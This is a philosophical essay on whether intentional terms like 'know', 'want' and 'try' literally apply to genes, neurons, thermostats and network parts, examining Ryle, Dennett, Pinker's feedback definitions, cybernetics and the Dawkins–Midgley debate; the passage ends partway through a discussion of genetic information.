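# Can the parts of organisms and machines know, want or try?

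## What are intentional concepts, and what is being asked about parts and machines?

Intentional concepts are the concepts people use when they describe something as directed at an object, a fact or an end. Knowing, wanting, trying, deciding and representing are examples, since one always knows something, wants something or tries to do something. In everyday speech, people apply these words to each other and, more hesitantly, to animals. But biologists also write that genes are selfish, neuroscientists write that a neuron decides, and engineers discuss what a thermostat or a piece of software is trying to do. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether such statements are literally true or useful figures of speech, and some philosophers hold that they make no sense, just as it makes no sense to ask what the number two weighs.

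### Being about something

These concepts pick out a property that philosophers call intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about something or represent it, whether an object, a property or a whole situation. A belief about the weather and a fear of dogs both have it. Words and pictures have it too, at least when someone uses them to convey what she thinks. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the entry compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets.

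Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that those targets need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes, though neither ever lived. Brentano also held that every mental phenomenon is directed at something and that no physical phenomenon is. Anyone who says that a gene or a thermostat is literally directed at an end must therefore either credit it with something mental or give up Brentano's claim.

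The encyclopedia's working example of an intentional state is Ava's belief that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Ava could also hope that he is one, or fear it. Believing, hoping and fearing are propositional attitudes, which are stances someone takes towards something that can be the case. The words after "that" give the state's content, which is what the state is about or represents as being so. The content determines what would make the state correct or mistaken, so Ava's belief is true if Jospin is a Socialist and false otherwise.

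Two beliefs about the same object can also differ in content. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for one planet. If Ava does not know this, she can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining. Whether someone kicked a man, by contrast, does not depend on how the man is described. If Jacques Chirac kicked Jospin, and Jospin was prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the man who was prime minister in 2001, even if Chirac did not know that Jospin held that office.

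People also say that clouds mean rain and that smoke means fire. Some philosophers have hoped to explain the content of thoughts in terms of natural regularities like these, but Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that they have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. When something smokes without burning, an onlooker may wrongly conclude that there is a fire, but the smoke itself is not mistaken, whereas Ava can be mistaken about Jospin. So it is fair to ask anyone who says that a nerve cell or a circuit represents something what would count as its representing that thing incorrectly.

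"Intentionality" is easily confused with doing things on purpose. Intending is only one of many intentional states, and a rather special one because of its role in bringing about action. A man who believes his keys are in the kitchen is in an intentional state even if he has no plans for them. Saying that a brain cell represents the edge of a table is therefore an intentional claim, although nobody supposes that the cell intends to do anything about the table.

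Consciousness is also a separate matter. A 1990 review of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Content and Consciousness* draws the contrast with pain. Someone can think about a pain she does not currently have, and her thought is then about something. Feeling a pain also involves the way it feels, which philosophers call its phenomenal side. A sleeper presumably still believes that Paris is in France without feeling anything. Some philosophers argue that intentionality ultimately depends on consciousness, but this does not follow from the definition alone. A person can ask whether a thermostat tries to keep a room warm without asking whether the thermostat feels the cold.

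### Ryle's visitor

People who call such talk senseless, as opposed to mistaken, take much of their vocabulary from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Descartes' myth*, a chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a foreigner on a first visit to Oxford or Cambridge. His hosts show him the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, scientific departments and offices, and he then asks where the university is. He is treating the university as one more building, when it is just the way in which all the things he has seen are organized. Ryle called this a category mistake. In the book's introduction, he explained the category of a concept as the set of ways in which it is logically legitimate to use it.

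Ryle's foreigner does not know how to use the word "university". Ryle was more interested in competent speakers who go wrong when they theorise. In his example, John Doe can be a friend or a stranger to Richard Roe, but not to the Average Taxpayer. If John Doe keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will come to picture a ghostly man whom he never meets. Ryle thought that René Descartes had made the same mistake by treating the mind as an extra thing alongside the body.

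This pattern does not exactly fit the case of genes and neurons. The foreigner takes an organised whole for one more item among its parts. People who object to "the neuron decides" have nearly the reverse complaint, that the speaker has attributed to a part what belongs to the organised whole. Ryle's label can cover both mistakes, since both speakers use a word where it does not work, but his own examples vary. The editor of the chapter for an MIT philosophy course comments that it is not completely clear what they have in common.

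The examples are all meant to be absurd rather than false. Ryle had written in 1938 that a sentence can have ordinary words and regular grammar and still be absurd, and so neither true nor false (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reproduces the passage). In the same encyclopedia's *Category Mistakes*, Ofra Magidor compares "2 + 2 = 5" with "The number two is blue", and then compares their negations. The first sentence is false, and its negation is true. The second is strange, and its negation, "The number two isn't blue", is about as strange.

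Calling a statement false requires a different kind of argument from calling it senseless. A critic who says it is false that neurons decide must offer facts about neurons, and new facts could prove the critic wrong. A critic who says the statement is senseless must instead explain the word "decide". On this view, no experiment with neurons could support the statement, because the statement has no meaning yet.

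Philosophers disagree about whether category mistakes are meaningless. In 1954 the logician Arthur Prior complained that anyone who thought them merely false had to count as a heretic. In 1960 W. V. Quine attributed the orthodox view, that they are meaningless, to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Some philosophers hold that the sentences mean something but are neither true nor false. One argument against meaninglessness, which Magidor treats as a real but not decisive difficulty, is that category mistakes can appear in meaningful reports. "John dreamt that the number two is green" is a perfectly good report of a dream, and it is hard to see how it could be if the words after "that" meant nothing.

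She also shows that whether a sentence sounds strange can depend on what people assume. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to speakers who assume that all priests are men, but ordinary to those who know that some are women. This is a problem for anyone who judges sentences by how they sound. A sentence about a neuron may sound absurd because of what "decide" means, or because the listener assumes something about neurons that could turn out to be wrong. A dictionary can't settle the matter either. A typical entry defines a category mistake as giving a thing a quality that can properly belong only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", this definition includes "Two is odd", since only odd numbers are odd, but that sentence is just false arithmetic.

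### A pain and the nerves

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two levels at which people explain what someone does. The personal level deals with people and their sensations and activities. The subpersonal level deals with brains and events in the nervous system. His example was pain. Suppose a woman burns her hand and snatches it back. We can say that she was in pain, that she knew where it hurt, and that this made her move. Dennett thought that nothing more could be said in the vocabulary that fits persons.

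Someone may still want to know how it works, and the answer will describe the nerves that carry signals from the skin, the brain regions they pass through, and the nerves that carry signals to the muscles. None of these is in pain, and a surgeon who traced the whole route would not find the pain along it. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) quotes Dennett's remark that by this stage "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

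In *Personal and Sub-Personal*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby (2000) clarifies the claim by comparing persons with gases. Physicists explain the behaviour of a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and then explain the same behaviour again by the motion of its molecules. But as Hornsby reads the early Dennett, moving from a person down to the nerves changes the subject rather than explaining the same thing in finer detail.

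Scientists do, however, apply some psychological words to parts of a person. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists divide human working memory into components, one of which "rehearses" speech-like sounds while another "discriminates" between relevant and irrelevant information. Dennett himself has written that parts of the visual system must have access to information that the person lacks, about the inner ear and about rapid eye movements. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether his distinction permits this way of talking.

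### Five sentences and four readings

The dispute is easier to follow with particular sentences in view, and five will do:

- A gene wants to replicate.
- A neuron decides.
- The left hemisphere knows.
- A thermostat tries to keep the room warm.
- A part of a network has a goal.

The network in the last sentence is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical settings that a training procedure has adjusted. A part of it might be a small group of those settings that work together.

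Someone may offer any of these sentences as literally true, using the verb in the same sense as when the subject is a person. A listener may take it in that sense and think the sentence false. Someone else may use the verb as a technical term with a narrower definition, as physicists do with "work". In their sense, a man holding a heavy suitcase perfectly still does no work, even if it tires him. Although Ryle was suspicious of misplaced words, he thought that most expressions change their meaning from one context to another, and he compared these meanings to different inflections of the same root.

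The sentence can also be read as a metaphor. In Magidor's example, a critic calls a poem pregnant, meaning that it is rich in ideas. We judge a metaphor by whether the comparison is apt, not whether it is literally true. On the last reading, the sentence is nonsense because the verb cannot apply to a subject of that kind.

| Sentence | Literal truth | Technical term | Metaphor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
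| A gene wants to replicate | The gene has a desire, and its content is that there should be more copies | The gene has effects that raise its chances of being copied | Picturing a schemer helps a reader work out which genes will spread | Only a creature that can pursue or go without something can want it, and a gene is a stretch of DNA |
| A neuron decides | The cell settles a question, as a juror does | The cell fires if its combined input passes a threshold | An all-or-nothing output resembles a verdict | Only what can weigh reasons or waver can decide |
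| The left hemisphere knows | Half a brain grasps a fact | That half holds information that can guide speech or movement | The person knows, and the speaker names the tissue involved in her place | Knowing belongs to the person, and half a brain is no candidate |
| A thermostat tries to keep the room warm | The device aims at a warm room | It compares a reading with a set value and switches the heating to close the gap | The householder is trying, and the device is the means | Only what can make an effort or give up can try |
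| A part of a network has a goal | The part has an aim of its own | The part ranks possible results by some measure and favours those that score high | "Goal" is shorthand for what the part adds to the performance of the whole | Only agents have goals, and a group of numbers is not an agent |

The columns can overlap. Many good metaphors would be category mistakes if taken literally, so a philosopher who calls "a neuron decides" literally nonsense can still allow it as a figure of speech. The figurative entry for the left hemisphere is strictly a metonym, which uses the name of one thing for another connected with it, as when Magidor's waiter says that the ham sandwich left without paying. Technical uses cause more trouble in practice, because a writer can define "decides" by a threshold and a few pages later draw conclusions that only the juror's kind of deciding would support.

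The sentences also raise more than one issue. One objection is that parts are being credited with what belongs to wholes, and another is that only living beings should be credited with such things at all. Only the second applies to the thermostat, which is a whole device. The first applies to the neuron and the hemisphere, which are living parts of a creature that undoubtedly does decide and know things. Both apply to the network's part, which is part of a machine. The gene is inside an organism, but its "wants" come from a story about copies spread over a great many organisms, so it is hard to say what the relevant whole would be.

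Negating a sentence is of limited help in deciding whether it makes sense. A householder who finds that the heating was set only to stop the pipes from freezing could correctly say, "The thermostat isn't trying to keep the room warm." This looks like evidence that the original sentence, "The thermostat is trying to keep the room warm," makes sense. But a philosopher who thinks the original is senseless when read literally can reply that the householder is using "trying" in the technical way, for what the device is set to do. "A gene doesn't want anything" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that genes happen to have no desires or that it is a mistake to look for desires in a gene.

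## What did Pinker propose, and does his argument work?

In *Deep Commonalities between Life and Mind*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker (2006) suggested that genes may literally try to replicate. He wrote it for a book in honour of Richard Dawkins, the biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins had always been careful to say that he was not crediting genes with conscious intentions, and that words like "selfish" were shorthand for technical concepts. The philosopher Mary Midgley had complained that genes could no more be selfish than atoms could be jealous. Pinker thought Dawkins might have been more cautious than he needed to be.

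Pinker tentatively wrote that "I sometimes wonder" whether genes might, in some abstract sense, literally be selfish, try to copy themselves and know about past environments. Near the end of the essay, he added that it would take a good philosopher to produce watertight definitions of words like "want" and "know" that covered minds, robots, living bodies and genes. He sketched definitions of knowing and trying himself, and argued that watertight ones ought to be possible.

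### From brains to other matter

Pinker's argument starts with how we explain people's actions. In the middle of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists refused to explain actions by beliefs and desires, which nobody could observe and which they considered as unscientific as ghosts. Later psychologists dropped this rule, partly because such explanations work so well. Pinker (1999), in *The Blank Slate, the Noble Savage, and the Ghost in the Machine*, gave the example of Bill, who gets on a bus because he wants to visit his grandmother and knows the bus will take him there. If Bill hated the sight of her, or knew the route had changed, he would not be on the bus.

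In the 2006 essay, Pinker went from people to everything else in roughly three steps:

1. Nobody can explain why it feels like something to be a human being, yet we go on saying that people know and want things. So our use of these words depends only on the functional role of a person's states, which means the part they play in a chain of computations.
2. Information processing gives a good explanation of the knowing and wanting that go on in a human brain.
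3. A brain is one hunk of matter among others. So there is no principled reason to avoid saying that other hunks of matter know and want things.

The claim about consciousness is missing a step. People could use the word "gold" long before anyone could explain what made something gold, but whether a ring was gold still depended on what it was made of. In the same way, "wants" might apply only to conscious creatures even though nobody can explain consciousness. Pinker needs a separate reason to think that it doesn't. Belief provides a fairly good one, since people keep their beliefs while they sleep. But sleepers are conscious at other times, so this doesn't show that something that is never conscious could believe anything.

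An early reply on the blog Conscious Entities attacked the second step. Pinker had set aside subjective experience as a mystery and treated the rest of the mind as a tractable scientific topic. The blogger thought this was breezy, because intentionality seemed to him about as hard to explain as the felt quality of experience. He also pointed out that cognitive scientists try to keep mental words out of the working parts of their theories. If someone explains how people know things by saying that some part of them knows things, he still has work to do. (Other philosophers object that it is the person who knows and wants, and never the brain.)

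Even if Pinker is right about both points, his conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It removes one reason for denying that a gene knows something, which is that the gene is made of the wrong stuff, but it doesn't show that any gene does. To know something, a gene would have to process information in whatever way makes it correct to say that a person knows something, so much depends on how Pinker defines words such as "know".

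### The two definitions

Pinker defines knowing as storing usable information. People store it in the pattern of connections between their neurons, and genes presumably store it in the sequence of bases in their DNA.

He defines trying by negative feedback, in which a system uses the results of what it has just done to correct what it does next. The system must perform some operation repeatedly or continuously, have a mechanism that is sensitive to the operation's effects on some state of the environment, and have a process that adjusts the next operation to make the environment more likely to end up in a given state. When a woman reaches for a cup, for example, her muscles move her arm, her eyes detect where her hand is, and her nervous system adjusts the next part of the movement.

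Pinker thinks the evolution of genes fits the same scheme. The operations are "extended phenotypes", Dawkins's term for all the effects genes have on the world, including those outside the body. These effects are "sensed" as differences in how many carriers die and how many offspring they have. The adjustment is the number of descendants in the next generation.

In his 1999 lecture, Pinker defined wanting and trying more strictly, as goal states that guide behaviour through feedback about the difference between the goal state and the current situation. So the system has to contain something that stands for the goal, and something has to register how far the current situation is from it. The 2006 definition requires only a loop that makes some outcome more likely, and this difference matters a lot for genes.

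### Genes, bodies and minds

Pinker proposes generic definitions that apply at several levels, which he thinks form a hierarchy rather than a continuum from genes to people. In his account, genes have the goal of making copies of themselves, which they can pursue by helping to build a body with goals of its own. His example is the viceroy butterfly, whose colouring fools predators because it resembles that of the more noxious monarch. The immediate goal of the colouring is to fool a predator, not to replicate a gene, and it depends on how the whole organism develops. Human minds are a further level. A person can imagine several courses of action and their likely consequences before acting, which makes human intelligence far more flexible than the intelligence Pinker attributes to genes and the bodies of plants.

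Goals also nest inside one mind. To make coffee, you have to grind beans, so you have to find the packet, and if there is no packet you have to go to the shop. Programmers handle such cases with a stack, which lets a program pause its main task, run a subroutine to achieve a smaller goal, and then return to where it was. Pinker extends this hierarchy upwards, so that a person's plans are subgoals and the replication of genes is the topmost goal.

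But Pinker warns readers to keep track of whose goal is in question. Selfish genes can build unselfish people, because being kind to relatives, for instance, can help the genes spread. Critics sometimes say that adoption and contraception refute evolutionary explanations of behaviour, since neither helps people spread their genes. Pinker replies that people don't generally aim to spread their genes. They want sex, and they want to look after their children. Among our ancestors, these desires tended to spread the relevant genes, but people can now have sex without having babies. He thinks people miss this because they mistake the genes' motives for a person's deepest hidden wishes.

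This is a good warning, but it makes the stack look less apt. If a friend turns up with a cup of coffee, you will cancel your trip to the shop, because you hold both goals and can see that the smaller one no longer serves the larger. A couple who use contraception stay interested in sex even though it no longer serves replication. During their lives, nothing checks whether the "subgoal" still serves the larger goal. So Pinker has shown that people's goals can differ from those of their genes, but his example also gives some reason to doubt that replication is a goal in the sense that getting coffee is.

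### Usable by whom?

The warning about levels also applies to Pinker's definition of knowing. Usable information must be usable by someone or something. The rings of an old oak hold information about which summers were wet, and a climate scientist can use it, but nobody would say that the oak knows about the summer of 1850. The obvious repair is to require that the system storing the information also uses it to guide what it does. Bill's memory of the bus route meets this requirement.

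DNA is a harder case. The machinery of a cell reads the DNA and builds proteins, eventually producing a moth whose wings match the bark on which its ancestors rested. If anything uses the stored information here, it is the cell or the moth. The gene is the record they use, and saying that it knows about the bark is a bit like saying that an address book knows where someone lives. Pinker reports that Dawkins wrote of animals knowing the past environments of their lineage, so that a camouflaged animal displays this knowledge on its skin. That claim fits the definition better because it attributes the knowledge to the animal rather than to its genes.

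Some philosophers would want more than this. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals and standards of success on how living things maintain themselves. Someone who extended their idea to knowing could say that information counts as usable only by something that can use it to keep itself going. A bacterium would qualify, but an address book or a thermostat would not. Pinker meant his definitions to cover machines, so he would have to give up part of that aim to accept this condition.

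Pinker's definition also doesn't require the stored information to be true. If soot blackens the bark of the trees, a pale moth's stored information is out of date, but it still guides its wings to develop the colouring that suited its ancestors. People can believe something false but can't know it, so the definition is closer to a definition of believing. Even then, Pinker would still have to explain why the stored information counts as being about the bark.

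### A thermostat and a gene

The definition of trying is easier to test, because we can work through examples with numbers. Take a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17, and suppose that at each step the heating closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap. The gap is 3 degrees, so the room warms by 0.9 degrees, to 17.9. That leaves a gap of 2.1 degrees, so it warms by another 0.63, to 18.53, and then by 0.44, to 18.97. After ten steps it is within a tenth of a degree of 20. (Many household thermostats simply switch the heating on and off, but they too compare a reading with a setting.)

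A thermostat has everything that Pinker asks for. A sensor detects the temperature, a controller adjusts the heating, and the setting on the dial is the target. If someone turns the dial to 22, the same device warms the room to 22. If someone opens a window and the room cools further below the target, the controller turns the heating up. The sensor can also be wrong. If the dial is set to 20, a lamp next to the sensor may make it read 20 while the rest of the room is at 17, and the heating then stays off when it should be on.

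Now suppose that 1 per cent of a population have a particular variant of a gene and leave 5 per cent more offspring than the others. The species is haploid, meaning that its members carry only one copy of each gene. For every 99 offspring the others leave, carriers will leave 1.05, so the variant's share in the next generation will be 1.05 divided by 100.05, or about 1.05 per cent. If the advantage lasts, more than half the population will have the variant after about 95 generations.

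Pinker says that differences in deaths and births detect the effect in this case, but those differences are the effect. A thermometer can be wrong because it is separate from the warmth of the room. Nothing in the population measures how many offspring the carriers have had, so nothing could misread it.

The variant also doesn't adjust what it does. Each copy in the 95th generation does what the copies did in the first, and there are more of them. Suppose instead that the climate changed at the start and carriers left 5 per cent fewer offspring than the others. The variant would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.95 per cent in the next generation, and it would do nothing differently. A person who was trying to get something and saw that they were failing would normally try harder or try something else.

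A target for the variant is also hard to find. A thermostat makes its biggest correction when the room is furthest from 20 degrees, because the gap drives the heating. The variant does not gain most when it is furthest from 100 per cent of the population, the target we could suggest for it. It gains only about 0.05 percentage points in a generation when it starts from 1 per cent, the furthest it gets from that target in this example. It gains about 1.2 points from 50 per cent and about 0.05 again from 99 per cent. Its early growth is like compound interest, in which more copies now mean more copies later. Engineers call that positive feedback, and Pinker's definition requires negative feedback.

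A defender of Pinker could change the example. Suppose birds eat the moths that stand out against the bark. Over many generations the average moth comes to match the bark, and if the bark slowly darkens, the moths darken too. This looks much more like a thermostat, because the mismatch drives the change, which slows as the mismatch shrinks. But now a whole population approaches the target, and the target is a colour, not a number of copies. No single gene is trying to do anything, and mutations aren't biased towards the bark's colour.

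Biologists can describe all this without saying that anything tried. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) called natural selection a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things. He also argued that biologists need explanations in terms of ends. On his view, we can say the moth's colouring is there for hiding without implying that selection or the genes had hiding as a goal.

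### Purpose as feedback

The idea of defining purpose by feedback is much older than Pinker's essay. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay on purpose that they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay became central to cybernetics, a new field concerned with complex systems.

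Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They admitted that this was vague, but they denied that all machines are purposeful. The makers of a roulette wheel design it to be purposeless. A clockmaker has a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed towards any final position. They counted a torpedo that seeks its target as purposeful in itself.

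They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is controlled by the margin of error, meaning the gap between where a thing is and its goal. This is negative feedback, and it goes wrong when a machine overcorrects so much that it swings further past the goal each time. Suppose a unit that both heats and cools corrected by 220 per cent of the gap at each step. Our room would go from 17 degrees to 23.6, then down to about 15.7. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand shakes more and more as the glass gets closer, and the water spills.

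These patients are a problem for Pinker's 2006 definition, which requires that the adjustments make reaching the goal more likely. Their adjustments make it less likely, yet they are certainly trying to drink. The 1999 version handles these cases better because it requires only that the process be designed to reduce the discrepancy.

Fast actions raise a similar difficulty. A snake may strike at a frog too quickly for any signal from the frog to alter the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still called this purposeful, though not teleological. Pinker's definition involves repeated operations and adjustments, so it seems to exclude any single attempt of this kind, such as one throw of a dart. He could answer that the thrower's skill came from earlier throws and their results, but a complete beginner can also try to hit the board.

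The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every part of the 1943 account. That account defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor noted that a still object would then be behaving if other things moved around it. The account also described a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation" with something else. Taylor took this to mean only that the two things stand in some mutual relation. If so, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops beside a tree satisfies this part of the definition.

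*Philosophy of Science* published Richard Taylor's criticism in October 1950, together with a reply and a rejoinder. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper.

Some of these objections don't affect Pinker. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignored how a thing worked inside. Pinker requires a mechanism that detects and another process that adjusts, so he can exclude both the still object and the stone.

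But Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes, and this doubt does affect Pinker's argument. In the example of the lamp beside the sensor, we said that the heating ought to be on because the room was cold. But the device was keeping its own sensor at 20 degrees perfectly well. If we say that its goal is a warm room, that may be because the householder wants one.

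In his rejoinder Taylor explained purpose by beliefs and desires. He used these words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Ralph Barton Perry had made a related proposal in 1917. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, he provisionally defined an action as purposeful if its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. A thermostat has a reading and a setting, but no expectation about what the heating will do. On either account, feedback is at most one means by which someone carries out a purpose.

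### Do the definitions let in too much?

Pinker's definitions don't apply to everything. He begins his essay with a joke in which the television host Jay Leno asks a passerby how the rain knew to carve four great presidents on Mount Rushmore, and the passerby supposes that it was luck. The definitions exclude the rain because it stored no information about presidents and made no adjustments to bring the rock closer to their likenesses. They also seem to exclude a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, since no part of the marble detects where it is.

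But Pinker's definition does cover the flush toilet, which *The Things We Do* uses as its first example of feedback control. When the water level drops, a float sinks and opens a valve, and the tank refills until the rising float shuts the valve. By Pinker's definition, the toilet tries to fill its tank. The definition also blurs a distinction we draw about ourselves. A man who opens a window on a hot day is trying to cool down. He also sweats, which is negative feedback too, but he isn't trying to sweat. Pinker could say that the man is trying to cool down when he opens the window, and that his body is trying to cool down when he sweats. That follows Pinker's rule about levels, but it assumes that bodies try, which is part of what he has to prove.

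How much this matters depends on what we expect from a shared explanation. In his 1999 lecture, Pinker admired Newton for showing that the same laws govern a falling apple and the moon. Physicists now say that the moon is literally falling around the earth, which once sounded odd, and Pinker hopes that we will come to talk about trying in the same way. But when chemists found that burning and rusting involve the same kind of reaction, they used a separate word for it, "oxidation", and did not start saying that rusting iron is burning. The blogger at Conscious Entities wanted a similar new vocabulary for biology, along the lines of Paul Grice's "natural meaning", the sense in which spots mean measles.

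I think the best reply for a defender of Pinker is to return to the 1999 version and tighten it.

A system tries to bring about a state if something in it specifies that state, something in it registers how far the system is from it, and the system changes what it does in ways designed to reduce the difference. This covers the woman reaching for a cup, the patient whose hand shakes, the torpedo and the thermostat. It also covers the toilet, which a defender can accept, just as physicists accept that a feather has mass, though very little. Human trying would then differ from the simplest kind by involving further abilities, such as imagining consequences beforehand and giving up one plan for another.

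This version answers many of the counterexamples, though sweating is still a difficult case, and Taylor could still ask who decides what the thermostat's goal is. The gene variant has no stored target and registers no error, so on this definition it isn't trying to replicate. Pinker would therefore have to give up his opening example, but he could keep his more general point that being made of metal or DNA doesn't by itself prevent a thing from having a goal. His claim that genes store information about past environments doesn't depend on feedback, and could be true even if genes never try to do anything.

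## Do genes literally carry information or pursue goals?

Pinker thought that Dawkins had been too cautious about the title of *The Selfish Gene*. But Dawkins's *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) had already said that when biologists call something selfish, they do not mean it even as a metaphor. The paper was a reply to Mary Midgley's *Gene-juggling* (1979), which had attacked both his book and an admiring article about it by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Midgley's paper and Dawkins's reply both appeared in the journal *Philosophy*.

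Midgley mixed an objection about meaning with complaints about genetics and morals. The objection about meaning is that a creature can't be selfish unless it can have certain thoughts. A robin driving intruders off its territory doesn't weigh their claims, foresee that they will starve and decide in its own favour. So the robin isn't selfish, she wrote, and "just wants the place clear". Nor would she call it unthinkingly selfish, since it could never have had the thought in question. A gene is a much weaker candidate for selfishness than a robin, because self-interest needs a self and there are no selves in DNA. On this objection, calling genes selfish is a category mistake, and no discovery about DNA would answer that charge.

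Midgley's objections to Dawkins's genetics could be right even if the phrase "selfish gene" made sense. Dawkins described imaginary birds whose genes make them help everyone, cheat everyone, or bear grudges against birds that failed to return a favour. Midgley objected that a single gene does not govern a whole strategy. Most traits depend on many genes, most genes affect many traits, and a gene's effects depend on the other genes around it.

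Dawkins replied that she had misunderstood what geneticists mean by a gene "for" something. A gene for brown eyes accounts for a difference in eye colour between people who have it and people who have an alternative version, given a normal environment and the usual other genes. It doesn't make brown eyes by itself. He compared DNA to a recipe. Changing one word of a recipe can change the whole cake, even though no crumb corresponds to that word. In this sense there could even be a gene for reading, if people with the alternative version had a brain lesion that prevented them from learning to read. This is a good answer, because natural selection also works on differences between individuals.

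The moral complaint was that Dawkins told people they were like Chicago gangsters, which made trying to behave decently look futile. He protested that the gangsters stood for genes. His point was only that anyone who has prospered for years in a tough world probably has certain qualities, and he could have used a man who had risen in the Church of England as his example. But Midgley could also quote his advice to teach generosity "because we are born selfish", which is about people. A reader could reject that advice and still accept everything the book says about genes.

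### What Dawkins meant by "selfish"

Dawkins defines an entity as altruistic if it behaves in a way that increases another such entity's welfare at the expense of its own, and as selfish if its behaviour has the opposite effect. "Welfare" means chances of survival, and motives are irrelevant. An oak that grew fewer leaves than would be best for it, and so left more light for nearby saplings, would be altruistic. When Midgley objected that genes can't be selfish, Dawkins asked why she had not also objected to physicists saying that fundamental particles have charm.

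Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for losing her temper but kept her basic objections. She argued that a technical sense of a word should be a restricted form of its ordinary sense, and that the technical sense of "selfish" is not, because the ordinary word is about motives. Physicists can use "charm" as a technical term because nobody could read their sentences in the everyday sense, but many sentences about selfish genes make sense when read that way, and they sound like an old theory that everyone is out for himself. She asked why biologists had not chosen "self-replicating" or "competitive", and advised anyone using "selfish" technically not to put it near "ruthless" or in the title.

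She has a strong case against the choice of word, but biologists can state truths in badly chosen words. The definition gives "genes are selfish" a clear, testable meaning by removing everything intentional from the concept. It could apply equally to streams. In what geologists call stream piracy, one stream erodes its way into the next valley and captures another stream's water. The first stream then lasts longer and the other may dry up. If streams count as entities, the first is selfish by this definition, but nobody would conclude that it wanted the water. Dawkins's defence therefore does not support Pinker's suggestion that genes literally try to copy themselves.

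The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *The Symbolic Gene*, thinks genes are selfish in the ordinary sense of the word. They promote their own survival at the expense of others, he writes, much as a cat eats all the food without considering the next cat. He compares "selfish" to "computer", a word that once applied only to people who did calculations. But machines get the same results as those people did, and the job required only correct results. Being selfish requires more than ending up better off than others, as Midgley's robin shows.

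McGinn also makes the more promising claim that genes literally contain symbols. Dawkins called living things "blindly programmed" to preserve their genes, and Midgley answered that only a conscious agent can literally program anything. Biologists still speak of codes, instructions and messages all the time.

### The code

A gene is a stretch of DNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a similar molecule whose bases biologists write as A, C, G and U. A structure called a ribosome then moves along the copy three bases at a time. Each group of three is called a codon, and there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible codons. Sixty-one of them correspond to the 20 standard amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The other three are stop signals, which mark the end of the protein.

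Groups of two bases would give only 16 combinations, which is too few for 20 amino acids. Groups of three give more than enough, so most amino acids have several codons. Leucine has six and tryptophan has one.

Small adaptor molecules match the codons to the amino acids. One end of an adaptor pairs with a codon, and the other carries the amino acid that an enzyme has attached. With different adaptors and enzymes, the same codon could go with a different amino acid. For example, UGA is normally a stop signal, but in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy and have some of their own DNA, it corresponds to tryptophan. Codons resemble words in this respect, since nothing about the sound of "dog" suits it to dogs.

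It is easy to show that genes carry information in one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* reports general agreement that biologists can legitimately use the concept from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, in which one thing carries information about another if learning the state of the first reduces our uncertainty about the second. Suppose all 64 codons are equally likely. Our uncertainty about which one is present is then log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If we learn that the cell has added leucine, only six codons remain possible, and our uncertainty falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The leucine therefore carries about 3.4 bits of information about the codon.

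This kind of information runs in both directions. The protein carries information about the gene just as the gene does about the protein, though no one says that proteins instruct genes. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, but it can't misrepresent fire. Anyone who says that genes contain instructions or messages therefore also has to explain how these can go wrong.

### Where the content might come from

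In *The Concept of Information in Biology* (2000), the biologist John Maynard Smith argued that natural selection gives genes content, much as an engineer gives a program content by designing it to do something. A gene has its present sequence because earlier copies with that sequence had effects that helped their carriers survive and reproduce. The cell's way of responding to the sequence also evolved. In his view, biologists who talk about genetic information are therefore attributing intentionality to genes, though nobody needs to have intended anything. Smoke doesn't have content in this sense, because fires don't produce it as a result of its past success in warning people.

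This allows for mistakes. When a ribosome inserts the wrong amino acid, we can say that the cell has failed to follow the instruction. Sickle-cell disease involves a different kind of failure. One altered base in a haemoglobin gene changes the codon GAG to GUG, so the cell adds valine instead of glutamic acid. The cell has followed the altered sequence correctly, so if the message contains an error, the error arose in copying.

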